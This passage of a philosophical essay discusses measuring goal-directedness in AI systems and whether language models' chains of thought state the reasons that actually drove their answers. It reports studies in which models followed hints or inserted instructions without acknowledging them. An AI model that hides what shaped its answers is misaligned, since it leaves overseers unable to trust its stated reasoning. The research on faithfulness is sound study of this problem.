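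Causalists will also ask whether the map caused the moves. A map can make a move sensible without guiding it, just as an agent can have a belief that makes an action reasonable without acting on it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity to match what it would be if the goal or the model were somewhere else. The moves changed only when they altered every layer of the network at once. Changing one layer at the places where they had read the map had no effect. They had found information about the maze in the model, but had not shown that this information caused its moves.

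### Whether a chosen model makes the result subjective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue more generally that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it. They support this with variations on the mouse:

- There is no cheese. Every path is then equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese.
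- A black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse counts as collecting black holes seems to depend on how we set up the problem.
- The mouse goes to the cheese, but its goal could be this piece, any cheese, any cheese today, or relief from hunger.
- Two mice race for the cheese, and what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do. The calculations soon become too long to carry out.

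MacDermott and colleagues proved that their score is 0 for any outcome that the mouse can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that when there is no cheese, 0 is also the highest score available, so every mouse is as goal-directed towards cheese as it could be. But a score of 0 bits means only that we have learned nothing from watching the mouse about whether it wants cheese. We can put cheese in the corridor and watch again. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

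The formula also handles the black hole. If both directions lead to the same outcome and so have the same utility, *q* gives each a probability of ½ whatever *β* is, and the score is 0. This is true whether or not we draw the mouse's movement as a cause of the outcome. But the two examples show that the score can't define what it is to have a goal. A mouse may search a corridor that contains no cheese, just as a cat may wait at an empty mousehole.

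The third example is harder because it raises Scheffler's question of why the cat's goal is a mouse and not a bowl of cream. More tests help with some versions of this question. Suppose one researcher says the mouse is after cheese and another says it is after anything yellow. In a corridor with only yellow cheese, both goals get the same score. With white cheese at one end and a yellow sponge at the other, the scores will differ. But nobody could test every possible description of a goal, and if a mouse has never had to choose between cheese today and cheese in general, there may be no fact about which it wants. That would leave its goal somewhat vague, but it wouldn't cast doubt on whether the mouse was heading for the cheese or away from it.

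The mouse's score depends on a choice of model, but that does not make it subjective. A passenger sitting on a moving train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Once we have chosen what to measure her speed against, nobody's opinion affects the answer. Likewise, two people who agree on the options, the outcomes and the utility will get 0.531 from the same behaviour, even if one of them is sure that mice have no goals.

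The comparison would fail if all choices of model were equally good. MacDermott and colleagues concede that a program with no randomness in its behaviour gets the highest possible score if we take its goal to be performing the very actions it performs, so they say it would not be very informative to score a language model against the text it writes. We can always find a goal in this way, but we would have chosen it to fit the behaviour, as with the desire of Dennett's lectern. If we instead name a goal in advance and check whether it still predicts the program's behaviour after we move the target, the prediction could turn out to be wrong, so its success is evidence for the goal.

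Even if a quantity is too hard to calculate for the racing mice, it can still have a definite value. Rajcic and Søgaard say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent. They don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided, and they ask researchers to state the assumptions behind them. They are right that a score doesn't measure an amount of goal inside the mouse. It describes how behaviour relates to a possible goal, and a claim about that relation can be true or false regardless of who makes it.

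### Stating a reason and acting on it

Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer a question. To find out whether the passage mentions what determined the answer, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the hint changes the model's answer to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. As with Al and his lawn, two considerations could each make sense of what the model does, but here the experimenter can remove one of them and run the model again.

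Researchers have found that models often don't mention the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested twelve models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint over 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and was 53.9% for hints that invited a model to agree with somebody.

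These rates depend partly on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three automatic classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited agreement, some of the methods gave matching results barely more often than they would by chance. A model might write that the professor favours C and then work through the chemistry, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as acknowledging the professor's influence.

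Many models produce "thinking" text separate from the answer they give the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In more than half of them, the model mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer. In 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would badly underestimate how often models mentioned the hint.

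An explanation can omit a reason without giving a false one. A woman who says she is running because it is the last train has told the truth, even if she doesn't add that it is cold. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that many of the omissions are harmless in this way. If a model leaves out the hint only because its reasoning is incomplete, the hint should appear in some attempts when the model writes its reasoning many times. Hints from a professor often did. With sixteen attempts at each question, one small model mentioned the hint at least once in close to 90% of cases, although two others stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in a pattern of black squares or in data attached to the question, further attempts made little difference. Incompleteness may therefore explain many of the omissions, but probably not those of the hidden hints.

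*Thought Branches* (2025) points out that an unmentioned hint might lead a model into an argument it would otherwise have rejected as obviously bad, or might slightly bias one step after another without appearing in the text. The paper proposes restarting the model from different points in its reasoning to see where the hint takes effect.

If the professor's remark only affects how a model weighs the chemistry, it is an explanatory reason for the answer and not a motivating one, like the subordinate's wealth in Butterfill's example. The model could then list every consideration it weighed without mentioning the remark that made the difference. If the model instead chose C because the professor favours C and then wrote an argument from chemistry, the argument would misstate the model's reason. An experimenter who sees the answer change when she adds the remark knows that it made a difference,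 but not yet in which of these two ways.

Some researchers have instead supplied a reason themselves. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which they inserted a sentence into a model's thinking that told it to leave an expected item out of its answer. In one version, the reason for leaving out Einstein was that pseudo-scientific groups had taken up his name, and in another it was hatred for humans. The researchers tested whether the model would follow the sentence and then mention it when explaining the answer. They concluded that the inserted sentences affected the answers but that the models did not disclose this. As in the choice blindness experiment, the researchers could check the stated reasons against what they had arranged.

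The inserted sentences show that written reasoning can affect what a model does. Young reports that when Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them, the effect on the answers differed substantially from task to task. Where spoiling the argument leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably did not depend on the argument, however good a reason it gave. In a simpler example of the same thing, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote down a good reason to measure the blocks again but built the towers after measuring each block only once.
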